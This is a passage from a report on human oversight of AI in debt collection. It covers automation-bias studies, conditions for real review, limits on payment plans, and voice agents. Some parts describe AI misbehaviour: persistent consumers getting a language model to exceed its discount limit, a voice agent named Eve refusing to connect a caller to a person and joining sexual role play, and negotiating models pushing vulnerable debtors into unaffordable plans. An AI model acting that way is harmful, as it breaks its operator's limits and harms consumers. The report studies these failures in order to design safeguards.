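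Some collectors have added a person to a process mainly to change how the law treats it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automatically dialled calls to mobile phones without consent, and a consumer can claim $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. For years, courts decided whether a system was automatic partly by asking whether it could dial without human intervention. Vendors responded with systems in which an employee, known as a clicker agent, clicked an on-screen box to launch each call. If someone answered, the software passed the call to a colleague, so the clicker agent never spoke to the consumer.

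In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal court in Florida held that the clicks were enough human intervention and ruled for the collector. Several other courts agreed. The person clicking had some control, since she could see how many colleagues were free and slow down when all were busy. But she did not judge whether the consumer owed the debt or whether calling him was a good idea. The software had already chosen the number, and under the test by effect, the software decided whom to call.

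In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court removed most of the reason for using clickers by limiting the federal definition of an automatic dialling system to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. That excludes most systems that dial from a list of debtors. Laws that depend only on whether a person took part still encourage the same tactic. An agency could have an employee click "approve" on every AI-drafted letter, which would create a record of human approval without improving the letters.

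### What reviewers catch in experiments

Experimenters can measure what reviewers catch by giving people material with known errors and counting how many they notice. Court records can't show what a reviewer would have caught with more time or better documents, because nobody knew which accounts were wrong. Much of the experimental research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

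Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong with the images in front of them.

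Language models can have a similar effect, although the drop was smaller in a trial with doctors in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Such training is probably worth having, but an agency can't count on it to make its reviewers catch errors.

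The participants most like collections staff were about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, in an experiment the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Larkfield therefore shouldn't rely on its collectors to notice when a model offers worse repayment plans to one group of consumers.

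None of these experiments involved debt collectors. A collector checking a note of a call she has just finished has an advantage over a radiologist reading an unfamiliar scan, but a collector with a queue waiting may have less patience than a doctor in a study. The exact percentages will differ at Larkfield, but the effects will probably run in the same direction, since they have appeared among both professionals and students and in quite different tasks.

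### Time, workload and rare errors

People who have to decide quickly tend to go along with an AI. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance while showing them an AI's prediction. The more seconds people had, the more often they moved away from a wrong prediction. This supports giving reviewers more time, but it doesn't establish how much time they need for a dispute letter or a lawsuit.

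A reviewer's other duties matter as much as the time available. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks on a simulated flight deck. After about 20 minutes, those whose system was consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently. A collector who approves payment plans between phone calls is dividing attention as the volunteers with several tasks did, while a quality assurance analyst who is only reviewing is closer to those who only monitored.

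Alerts can also cause reviewers to miss errors, because people stop looking where the software hasn't flagged anything. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. The instruments were always accurate, but the aid missed a few events. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of those events, compared with about 97% for students who had only the instruments. The red flags on the Pressler attorney's second monitor were a similar aid. An account that had passed every automated check looked safe, even if it had a problem the checks didn't cover.

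Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading is a different skill from visual search, but if the same thing happens with documents, Larkfield's reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors each time the vendor improves the AI.

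### Do explanations help?

To help reviewers catch a model's errors, vendors often offer explanations, such as a list of reasons why the model proposed a certain payment plan. The evidence that these help is mixed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on people who judged product reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

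*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants used an AI's suggestions to find their way out of mazes. Explanations reduced misplaced trust when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

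If the explanation for a payment plan is "income stability: high," a collector can only believe or disbelieve it. If it cites "Rent of $900, from the call on March 3 at 4 minutes 10 seconds," she can listen to that part of the call and may hear the consumer say that the rent is about to rise.

People also catch fewer errors when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people enthusiastic about it. Larkfield can't hire only sceptics, but it can stop requiring collectors to justify each change to a plan in writing when they can accept a plan with a single click.

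### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. His first objection is that, on the evidence, people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell them apart.

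Green's second objection is that the policies give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency that would hesitate to let a doubtful model decide alone can adopt it more comfortably with a human reviewer in place. If the model then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little power over either of them. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then have a say before the system goes into use.

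The court cases fit both objections fairly well. The signature of Pressler's attorney made a mass process look like individual legal judgement, and he could not have found most errors even if he had tried. But Green wrote about governments, which can hold public hearings before adopting a system. A private collection agency has no obvious equivalent beyond its clients and regulators.

European data protection authorities had anticipated part of the problem and raised the standard for review. In guidelines revised in 2018, a working party of EU regulators warned firms that they cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. It said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's ICO gives more practical advice. It tells firms to plan for human review when they design a system,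 to train reviewers, and to consider "mystery shopping", in which they feed in misleading data to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the result. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a briefing that describes human oversight as something an organisation has to design for.

Green could reply that no one knows whether better conditions help until someone measures the result, and he would be right. His point has some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either. That is encouraging for reviewers who know something the model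 does not, such as a collector after a call or an attorney with the original card statements open, but it gives little reason to have someone second-guess a queue score.

For a collections manager, the most useful part of Green's argument is that an agency should count a reviewer as a safeguard only after it has evidence that she catches errors.

### Conditions for a real check

The cases and experiments suggest five conditions that help a person's check catch errors. Colorado's rules on human review require some of them, but all five are worth meeting wherever a check matters.

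The reviewer needs to see source material that the software did not produce, and where practical she should look at it before she sees the AI's answer. For example, she can work out an affordable instalment from the consumer's budget before uncovering the model's figure, so that she has her own figure to compare it with. This takes longer, so it suits hardship cases and lawsuits better than routine notes.

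A reviewer needs enough time to check each file, and the agency has to measure how much is enough. A manager can ask a careful reviewer to check 20 files with no target, note the times, and set the daily quota from those. Dividing the available hours by the number of files gives only the time budgeted per file, not the time a careful check takes. The time should also be uninterrupted, because four minutes between phone calls are less useful than four minutes with no phone.

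The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the AI's output, and both the procedure manual and the software need to give it to her. If a letter she rejects goes back into a queue and comes out a day later with the same text, she has only delayed it.

A collector must not be penalized for overriding the AI. Few agencies would punish her for rejecting a bad plan, but a bonus tied to money collected does so indirectly, and so does a form that takes two minutes to fill in. The simplest remedy is to make accepting and rejecting equally easy. She could pick one reason from a short list for either choice, and her call target should be lowered to allow for the time she spends on both.

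The last condition is regular testing with planted errors, because reviewers can still miss errors in a workplace that meets the first four conditions. Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. This measures how well screeners detect threats, and it may also improve their detection, since they see threats more often than they would if they saw only what passengers carry.

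Reviewers should know in advance that some errors are planted to test them, but not where. If an agency plants errors without warning, reviewers will learn to reject anything unusual, and the agency will learn little about how they normally work. Results are more useful by type of error than as a single score, because a team might catch nearly all the wrong balances but hardly any missing disputes. When reviewers keep missing one type, it's usually better to change the screen or the software than to tell them to concentrate.

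### Choosing whom to sue

Larkfield's model ranks accounts by expected recovery and does not estimate whether the consumer owes the money. If a data file has been linked to the wrong person, and that person has a steady job, the signs of employment raise the account's rank even though that person doesn't owe the debt. The attorney therefore can't treat a high rank as a sign of a strong case, and it is better if the software hides the rank until she has reached her own decision.

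The Hanna order is a good model for an attorney's review, though it binds only that firm and those acting with it. The court barred the firm from suing unless the attorney on the case had opened the consumer's file in software that logs access, reviewed original account documents, and certified that the suit met the order's terms. The attorney also had to confirm that the time limit for suing had not passed, that there was no bankruptcy, and that the consumer's identity and address were correct. For those three checks, the attorney could use methods "proven to be historically reliable and accurate", which leaves room for software, but the order made no such allowance for the document review.

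| Question for the attorney | Evidence in view | What software may do first |
|---|---|---|
| Does this consumer owe this amount? | Contract, statements and payment history from the creditor | Remove accounts with no original documents |
| Is this the right person, at the right address? | Application or statement, and a recent address record | Flag mismatched names, birth dates and addresses |
| Is there still time to sue? | Date of last payment, and the law that governs the contract | Calculate the deadline and flag close cases |
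| Is she bankrupt, or has she died? | Search results from the past few days | Run the search and remove matches |
| Has she disputed the debt or reported hardship? | Her letters, call notes and linked recordings | Collect them in one place, without summarising them |

Larkfield sues for the original creditors, which are the card issuers and the hospital group. If it worked for debt buyers, the attorney would also need proof of each sale of the debt, which the Hanna order also requires. The attorney still needs documents when the client provides an affidavit. The attorney could occasionally call the employee who signed the affidavit and ask what he looked at.

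Suppose the model lists 300 accounts this month and the software removes 110 that have no original documents. The attorney needed ten minutes a file in an unhurried trial, so the remaining 190 would take her about 32 hours. She has set aside four hours, which is enough for 24 files. Larkfield can buy more of an attorney's time or sue fewer people. If it sends her all 190 anyway, she will have about 76 seconds for each account, which is far more than Bock got but still too little to read a card contract.

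How her employer pays her matters as much as it does for collectors. A fee for each lawsuit filed would reward her for approving weak cases, so Larkfield should pay her for each file she reviews and count an account she strikes as finished work.

For lawsuits, the planted errors could include a deadline that passed three weeks ago, a payment that appears on the last statement but was never subtracted from the balance, or a son with the same name and address as the debtor. The software has to block these files from reaching a court, whatever the attorney types. Estimating her catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If she catches nine out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If she catches 45 out of 50, the range narrows to roughly 78% to 97%, but at 24 files a month, Larkfield would need most of a year or more to plant that many without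 overloading the attorney.

In the meantime, a second attorney can reread a few approved files each month. She should include cases that ended in a default judgment as well as those that consumers contested. Most people the Hanna firm sued either never appeared or settled. If a consumer doesn't answer a lawsuit over someone else's debt, there is no complaint or dismissal to reveal the error, and the file looks the same as one from a successful case.

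## Who should settle payment plans, disputes and hardship cases?

Few of Larkfield's accounts reach its attorney. For most consumers, the decisions that matter come earlier, when the agency sets an instalment, rejects a complaint about the balance, or keeps calling someone who has just lost her income. Software can make any of these decisions without speaking to the consumer. It can safely make the many whose outcome favours her or is easy to reverse, but a person should make the rest.

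### Offers inside fixed limits

Larkfield uses a form of exception review. It has turned its card issuers' rules on discounts and instalments into *pre-approved limits*. The software may grant an offer that meets every limit, and it sends everything else to a person.

| Limit | Software may grant | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Up to 40% off for a single payment | A larger discount, which also needs the creditor's consent |
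| Term | 3 to 24 monthly instalments | A longer plan, or a break from payments |
| Affordability | An instalment of up to half the consumer's spare income, from a budget she confirmed in the past 30 days | A higher instalment, or any plan without a recent budget |
| Account status | Accounts with no open dispute, hardship report or legal bar | Accounts with any of these |
| Answer | Yes | No |

For example, a consumer who owes $1,800 and has $240 a month left after essential costs has a limit of $120 a month, so the software can offer her any plan of 15 to 24 months. If she had only $100 left, her limit would be $50. Even a 24-month plan would require $75 a month, so the case would go to a team leader.

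Ordinary code should check each offer against the limits, separately from the language model that writes or speaks to the consumer. A model instructed to stay under 40% will usually do so, but a persistent consumer may get it to offer 45%. Larkfield would then have to break its promise or pay for an offer it had no authority to make.

McNamara considers payment-plan tools among the less risky uses, which is reasonable for offers that stay within these limits. The affordability limit is the weakest, because code can check the arithmetic in a budget but can't detect that the consumer forgot her car insurance. Asking her to confirm each line takes a minute or two and catches some of these omissions.

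### Why a refusal needs a closer look

If the software is too generous, the creditor loses money it has already agreed to risk, and the loss shows up in its recovery figures. A wrong refusal is much harder to detect because the consumer hangs up, the balance stays unpaid, and her file looks like that of someone who never meant to pay. A few months later, the model may select her for a lawsuit.

An unaffordable plan can be worse because it looks like a success at first. The agency records an agreement, and the collector may earn a bonus. Two months later, the consumer misses an instalment, or pays it and can't pay her rent.

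Software can also turn a consumer down without an explicit rejection. A payment page might list only three plans, none of which the consumer can afford, or a chatbot might answer every offer of $60 by asking for $150 again. Larkfield should therefore log a refusal whenever a consumer names an amount and leaves without a plan. If that happens 15 times a day and each review takes ten minutes, its five team leaders would each spend half an hour a day on these reviews.

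The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates debt collectors in the UK, already treats refusals with more suspicion than offers. *CONC 7.14 Settlements, disputed and deadlocked debt*, part of the FCA's consumer credit rules, requires firms to give due consideration to reasonable repayment offers. A firm that rejects a proposal from someone in arrears must clearly explain why and must not intimidate them into offering more. It can make a counter-offer but should give them reasonable time to consider it. A chatbot whose offers expire in ten minutes would probably not meet that requirement.

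US federal law has no general equivalent, although Colorado's right to human review may cover some refusals because the state's law mentions instalment plans. Hospital debts are a partial exception. A nonprofit hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance before the hospital or an agency acting for it sues the patient or reports the debt to a credit bureau.

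Generous offers can also harm borrowers. A lender that forgives $600 or more generally has to report the amount to the tax authorities, who may count it as income. In many states, even a small payment on an old debt restarts the time limit for suing. Larkfield should not make automatic offers on debts near or past that limit.

### How language models negotiate

Two studies have tested how language models bargain over debts. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, supported both studies, and its researchers took part in them.

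Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, had one model play the collector and another the debtor. They had to agree on a discount of up to 30%, a first payment, a deadline of up to 14 days for that payment, and 3 to 24 monthly instalments. Only the model playing the debtor was given the debtor's income, assets and spending, so the collector had to ask about them. The researchers generated 975 artificial debtors from a company's real debt records and tested the models on 390 of them.

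The study used 13 measures, including three summary indices. One index measures how much the creditor recovers and how fast. Another estimates the debtor's financial health, mainly from how long she would be in severe difficulty under the agreed plan. The third combines the first two.

Two finance professionals did the same task as a human baseline. They recovered 98.5% of the debt on average, while the 14 models recovered between 87% and 96%. On the combined index, the professionals scored 0.840 and the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 0.789. Wang and colleagues conclude that models concede too much. But the collector's instructions were to avoid discounts and push for at least 25% up front, so this partly means that the models conceded more than the creditor wanted. Two people are also too few to represent human collectors.

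The combined index gives the creditor's side twice the weight of the debtor's. With equal weights, the professionals still lead, by about 0.80 to 0.77, but the models' ranking changes a great deal. GPT-4o drops from second place to thirteenth because it recovered money quickly but had the worst score for the debtor's financial health. An agency that picked a model by the combined index would be accepting its two-to-one weighting in favor of the creditor, perhaps without knowing it.

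The researchers also gave the collector two AI helpers, one to plan the negotiation and one to judge each proposal. The combined score rose from 0.746 to 0.814, but the debtor's health index fell from 0.771 to 0.706. Larkfield therefore shouldn't assume that a second model checking the first will protect consumers.

Real debtors are often angry, evasive or confused, but the debtors in the 2025 study were fairly rational. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this with DebtBench, a public test built from real collection conversations at one company. It has 11,000 invented debtors, 1,000 of them for testing. Each has a personality, mood, life story and some level of legal and financial knowledge. A language model again played the debtor, and 16 models took turns as the collector.

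Twelve of the 16 models reached an agreement in fewer than 75% of conversations. GPT-4o reached one in 89%. DebtGPT, a small model the researchers trained for the task, reached one in 84%, compared with 73% for the model it was built from. The study gives no scores for human collectors, so it can't show whether any of these models does better than a person.

Averaged across the models, hostile debtors agreed to a plan in 53% of conversations and "helpless" ones in 80%. But the helpless group got the least affordable plans, and about 9% of their agreements failed the study's test of long-term affordability. A system that is good at getting agreement may therefore produce the worst outcomes for people who find it hard to say no.

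Even that test is lenient, because it compares instalments with 95% of the debtor's income without subtracting living costs. In one sample conversation, a debtor named Kelly earns 180 yuan a day and says she can barely cover rent, food and transport. The test would allow instalments of 5,130 yuan from her monthly income of 5,400.

Yang and colleagues also describe an unemployed debtor, Leo. An untrained model gave him a 20% discount, with 15% due up front and the rest over 12 months. DebtGPT gave him no discount, with 20% due up front and the rest over the same period, which the researchers call the higher-quality deal. On a $1,000 debt, before any interest, Leo would pay $120 now and about $57 a month under the first plan, and $200 now and about $67 a month under the second. Neither published exchange includes a question about what he is living on. The first exchange also refers to a discount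 of only 10%, although the recorded agreement lists 20%. That may be an error in the paper, but the same mismatch in a real account would lead to a dispute.

The researchers acknowledge that their simulated debtors' finances never change, that simulated speech may differ from real speech, and that one company's customers may not represent people elsewhere. Simulated debtors also can't skip meals to pay an instalment or default in the fourth month. In both studies, every debtor owes the stated balance, so neither shows how a model handles a debt that is wrong.

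### Detecting, pausing and resolving

Some events should stop ordinary collection, including a dispute, a bankruptcy, a death, identity theft, or a letter from the consumer's lawyer. Each time, the agency has to detect the event, pause collection, and resolve the case. Software can do much of the detecting and all of the pausing, but a person should resolve any case that might go against the consumer.

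| Event | What software can detect | What it pauses | Who resolves it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | "I paid that" in a letter, chat or transcript | Collection, and any credit report not marked as disputed | Trained collector, from the creditor's documents |
| Bankruptcy | A match in court records | Contact, payments and lawsuits | Attorney, by confirming that the case is hers and covers this debt |
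| Death | A match in death records, or a relative's message | Calls and letters to the household | Compliance officer, by confirming the death and who handles the estate |
| Identity theft | "I never had this card", or a police report | Collection and credit reporting | Compliance officer, from the original application and the creditor's fraud team |
| Legal representation | A lawyer's letter, or "talk to my lawyer" | Direct contact with the consumer | Collector, by asking the lawyer whether he acts for her on this debt |

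An automatic pause is usually safe because a mistaken one does little harm. If the software misreads a message and pauses an account, a collector reads the message the next morning and lifts the pause, and the creditor loses a day. Wrongly rejecting a dispute can do more harm, because the consumer reads in a letter that she owes the money and may believe it and pay, or give up the dispute.

The law sometimes requires collectors to pause anyway. In the US, a bankruptcy filing halts most collection immediately, and a collector generally can't contact a consumer directly once it knows that a lawyer represents her on the debt. In the UK, the FCA requires firms to suspend recovery when a customer disputes a debt on valid grounds "or what may be valid grounds". Software can apply this low standard fairly well because it only has to spot a possible dispute.

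Resolving a dispute requires evidence. The same UK rules require the firm to show that it has the right person and amount. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a UK charity, says creditors must not require someone to supply information to prove that they are not the debtor. The FCA's *CONC 7.5 Pursuing and recovering repayments* also forbids a firm to keep demanding payment without clear justification or evidence that the customer's claim is invalid. As *Johnson v. MBNA* showed, the agency's own data file isn't enough when the consumer disputes that file.

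A pause is safe only if it covers the call queue, the voice agent's dialling list, letters waiting at the printer, the monthly credit report and the lawsuit list. Larkfield also has to keep the reason for a pause inside the agency until someone has checked it. If a name matches a death record, for example, Larkfield should stop calling but not yet tell a credit bureau that the consumer has died, because a wrong report of death can leave a living person unable to borrow.

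A person should also decide when a pause ends. If the software restarts collection after 30 days because nobody has looked at the dispute, it has in effect rejected the dispute. UK firms must also pause collection for a consumer who is working out a repayment plan. The FCA's *CONC 7.3 Treatment of customers in or approaching arrears or in default* suggests 30 days, and another 30 if there is reasonable evidence of progress. A collector should judge that progress, though software can count the days.

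A few consumers will probably learn to type "I dispute this" whenever they want the calls to stop, which worries some managers. But the pause doesn't cancel the debt, and if a consumer only repeats an earlier dispute, Regulation F lets the collector respond with a short explanation that refers to the first reply. Larkfield can also let software resolve small disputes in the consumer's favour. For example, if a consumer disputes a $12 fee and the creditor has agreed to waive such fees, the software can remove it, because checking the claim would cost more than the fee.

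### What the UK expects in hardship cases

UK rules on hardship are far more detailed than US federal law and make a useful model for Larkfield, though they don't bind it. The FCA requires firms to treat people in arrears with forbearance, which can mean freezing interest or accepting very small payments, or none, for a time. Firms must also take all reasonable steps to make sure a repayment plan is sustainable. Under FCA guidance, a plan is unlikely to be sustainable if the consumer can't also pay for housing, food and utilities, and Kelly's plan would clearly fail that test. Firms also must not press people to borrow in order to repay.

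The FCA requires the budget assessment to be objective, but doesn't require a person to do it. Software with a standard budget form may well be more objective than a collector whose bonus depends on the result. But a firm must take into account circumstances of which it "is or should be aware". Once software has transcribed a call in which a consumer mentions losing her job, the firm will find it very hard to claim that it didn't know.

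The UK also expects firms to take extra care with vulnerable customers, meaning people whose health, recent life events, money troubles or limited skills make them more likely to come to harm. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) sets out how firms should understand and meet these customers' needs. The FCA's 2025 review, *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances*, lists using AI to help identify signs of vulnerability as good practice. That example came from work with seven banks and building societies, and the review doesn't report how many vulnerable customers the AI missed. Most of the 29 firms whose monitoring it examined could not show that they effectively tracked and acted on results for vulnerable customers.

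The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the regulator's supervision of firms and from tests in its AI Lab. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposed no new rules but wanted meaningful human oversight instead of box-ticking. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm's chatbot used a regularly updated list of vulnerability signals to flag people who might need a human adviser. The examples of poor practice included shutting vulnerable consumers out of AI services by default. A flag should therefore give the consumer the option of a human adviser while keeping the chatbot available. A consumer who is removed from the chatbot and left on hold for 40 minutes is worse off for having been flagged.

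### Should software look for vulnerable people?

The main argument for automated detection is that many people never ask for help. *Vulnerable customers*, an article by Asthana and Lovegrove of the consultancy Grant Thornton, cites an FCA finding that 58% of vulnerable customers don't disclose their circumstances to financial firms. Staff also miss some signs. Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026) reports that the FCA criticised over-reliance on staff judgement in its 2026 findings on payments firms.

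Software also misses people in hardship, and it can make collectors less watchful. Suppose 200 of Larkfield's 2,000 daily calls involve serious hardship. Collectors notice 120 of them and software flags 150, with 100 found by both. Together they find 170 and miss 30. If the collectors leave the job to the software, the number missed rises to 50. The software should therefore be able to add a hardship flag but never remove one set by a collector. A false alarm usually means one unnecessary question for the consumer.

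It is harder to defend inferring things the consumer hasn't told the agency. A model could guess that she is depressed from when she sends messages, or that she is ill from pharmacy purchases on her card. She may never have told her family about either condition. The guess may also be wrong, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know about it.

The same information could also help a collector press harder. To make its simulated debtors realistic, DebtBench used a language model to rate each debtor's emotional resilience from a transcript, with "extremely vulnerable" at the bottom of the scale. A firm could use such a rating to offer support. But the helpless debtors in DebtBench's tests readily agreed to plans they were less able to afford, so a firm that cared only about recoveries could use the rating to decide whom to push.

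On balance, Larkfield should let software look for signs of hardship in what consumers tell or write to the agency and in missed plan payments, but the agency should not buy or infer health data. Collectors can ask every consumer the same question, such as whether anything makes it harder to deal with the account, and note the help each one needs without recording a diagnosis. Larkfield should keep the hardship flag out of the models that rank the queue, set offers and decide whom to sue, though a fixed rule should use it to send flagged cases to a person.

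Identifying vulnerable customers achieves little unless firms also change how they treat them. When the FCA asked firms how they adapted products and services for vulnerable people, many described only how they identified them (Tuahene, 2026, *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*). About half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to Legal 500, so a bare "vulnerable" label would cover too many people to be useful. A specific flag, such as "send letters in large print" or "no payments until June", is more useful because the next collector knows what to do.

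### A lost job and a doubtful balance

According to Larkfield's file, Renee, an invented consumer, owes $2,400 on a credit card. She tells a collector on the phone, "I got laid off three weeks ago, and that balance looks high. I paid $300 in April." The plan tool proposes 12 instalments of $200. This is within the term limit, and it passes the affordability limit because the tool uses a budget Renee confirmed 26 days ago, when she still had a job and $420 a month to spare. Only the account-status limit can stop the plan, and only if someone records what she has just said.

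The collector records both the dispute and the hardship before saving the call note, and the software pauses the account. Larkfield pauses accounts even for oral disputes like Renee's, although federal law doesn't require it. The collector doesn't offer her the plan. He tells her that she doesn't have to pay anything while the agency checks the dispute, and explains how to put it in writing.

The language model then drafts a reply confirming that Renee owes $2,400, the balance in the account file. A trained collector rejects the draft and asks for the card issuer's statements and the previous agency's payment log. The log shows that she paid $300 on April 14, and the statements show that the issuer never received it, so the correct balance is $2,100. The compliance officer also checks other accounts from that agency for missing payments.

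Renee now receives $1,650 a month in unemployment benefits and spends $1,600 on essentials, which leaves $50, so her payment limit is $25 a month. Even over 24 months, the instalments would be $87.50 a month. The software could offer a 40% discount if it ignored her hardship flag, but she would have to borrow money to pay the remaining $1,260. The case goes to a team leader, who gives her three months without payments under the issuer's hardship policy. He also asks the issuer not to add interest and gives her the number of a nonprofit credit counsellor.

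| Step | Reviewer | What Larkfield records |
|---|---|---|
| Renee's call | Collector on the call | Her words, both flags, link to the recording |
| Pause | Collector, who confirms it the same day | Each system that stopped, and when |
| Balance | Trained collector | Statements, payment log, rejected draft, corrected letter |
| Break from payments | Team leader | New budget, plans that failed the limits, reason for the break, review date |
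| Review after three months | Team leader | Updated budget, plans offered, Renee's choice |

At the review, Renee has a new job and $350 a month to spare. The team leader clears the hardship flag, so the software can now offer her 12 instalments of $175, half her spare income. She chooses 18 instalments of about $117 instead, which is also within the limits.

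## What oversight do AI agents that talk to consumers need?

Larkfield's collector could reject the draft letter to Renee because a letter can be held until someone has read the statements. On a phone call, the voice agent has to answer within about a second, or the consumer will think the line has gone dead. If a collector had to approve each answer first, every exchange would include a long silence, and talking to the consumer himself would be quicker.

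The agency therefore has to limit in advance what the agent may say and do, and have analysts check recordings afterwards. A person can also take over during a call, but they will usually learn that they are needed only if software alerts them. Suppose the voice agent has 100 three-minute conversations an hour, so that about five are going on at any moment. A team leader can listen to only one of them, and she also has twelve collectors to supervise.

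### Approving every sentence in advance

One design comes close to prior approval. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a voice agent for debt collection calls in Thailand. Its language model chooses sentences from a catalogue that the client has approved, instead of composing its own, and ordinary software fills in the balance and dates. One typical catalogue has 57 entries. A compliance officer can read the whole catalogue in an afternoon, and the agent can't make a threat that isn't in it. But it can say an approved sentence at the wrong time, for example by stating the balance before confirming who has answered.

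The researchers, who work for the company Amity AI, wanted to know whether a small model could follow a creditor's procedure that it had not been trained on. Thai law requires a collector to confirm the debtor's identity before mentioning the debt, and then to name the creditor and the amount. Each creditor adds its own steps. The researchers wrote every procedure as a document that software can read, listing the stages of the call, the sentences allowed at each stage and the checks that must come first. They generated 340 variants from eight base procedures and trained the model on 2,506 artificial conversations based on 297 of them. They excluded all variants of one base procedure from the training.

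The test used 43 scripted calls under four unseen procedures, and a call passed only if the agent passed every check. The model passed 15 calls before training and 40 afterwards. For the one procedure unrelated to any in the training data, passes rose from 8 of 21 calls to 18. The trained model failed 7% of all calls and 14% of those under that procedure. An untrained model three times the size passed 37 calls but was too big for the client's hardware.

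All three failures occurred under the unfamiliar procedure. In each, the agent said everything it was required to say but recorded the wrong outcome for the call. An outcome code can determine whether a consumer gets another call, so a wrong one can cause problems even when the conversation was polite.

These figures can't predict an error rate on real calls. The test used text and simulated callers, so it did not include unclear speech or background noise. In the typical procedure, only 8 of 35 rules were in a form that software could check, and the test did not cover permitted hours or call frequency.

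The study's audit of the procedures may be more useful to a compliance officer than the pass rates. The training conversations and the test came from the same document, so a mistake in it could affect both without lowering the score. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues found 11 defects, three of which the test missed. In three procedures, for example, a silent line counted as a successful call. Another defect, which the test did expose, revealed the balance to an unverified person in about 1% of the generated conversations. A high score shows only that the agent followed the document, so someone who didn't write the document should check it against the law.

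### A settled debt of $266

A voice agent without such limits can go wrong in several ways on one call. Futurism, summarising a WIRED report, describes a Seattle man called Ben who had already settled a $266 dispute with a former landlord when Eve, a voice agent used by the collector ProCollect, called him. Eve asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer, and would not connect him to a person. Ben tested what it would say and eventually drew it into quasi-sexual role play. After a few minutes of this, the call went to an employee, who confirmed that the debt had been settled.

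This is one consumer's account, reported secondhand and without ProCollect's side, but it is detailed enough to check each control separately.

The data check probably failed first. The employee could confirm the settlement while Ben was on the line, so the agency seems to have had the information. If the software had looked for it before dialling, Ben would not have received the call.

Eve's failure to transfer Ben is much clearer than any failure to recognise a dispute, because Futurism doesn't say whether he told Eve that he had settled. A request for a person also needs almost no interpretation, unlike a dispute phrased as "I never had this card".

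Eve also seems to have had few limits on what it could say, since an agent restricted to approved sentences could not have joined in the role play. Ben knew he owed nothing and had time to experiment. A less certain consumer might have paid the $266, and the agency would have recorded the call as a success.

### AI and human callers at a Chinese lender

Most accounts of AI callers are anecdotes like Ben's or claims by companies. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses much better data, from a large Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase missed instalments. The records cover more than 22 million overdue cases from April 2021 to December 2023.

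The AI was far simpler than a current voice agent. Its synthetic voice was easy to recognise, and it sorted each reply into one of seven categories, each with a matching script. It usually asked the borrower to pay within two hours. If she said she had already paid, it asked her to double-check her accounts. If her reply fitted no category, it told her to contact customer service and ended the call.

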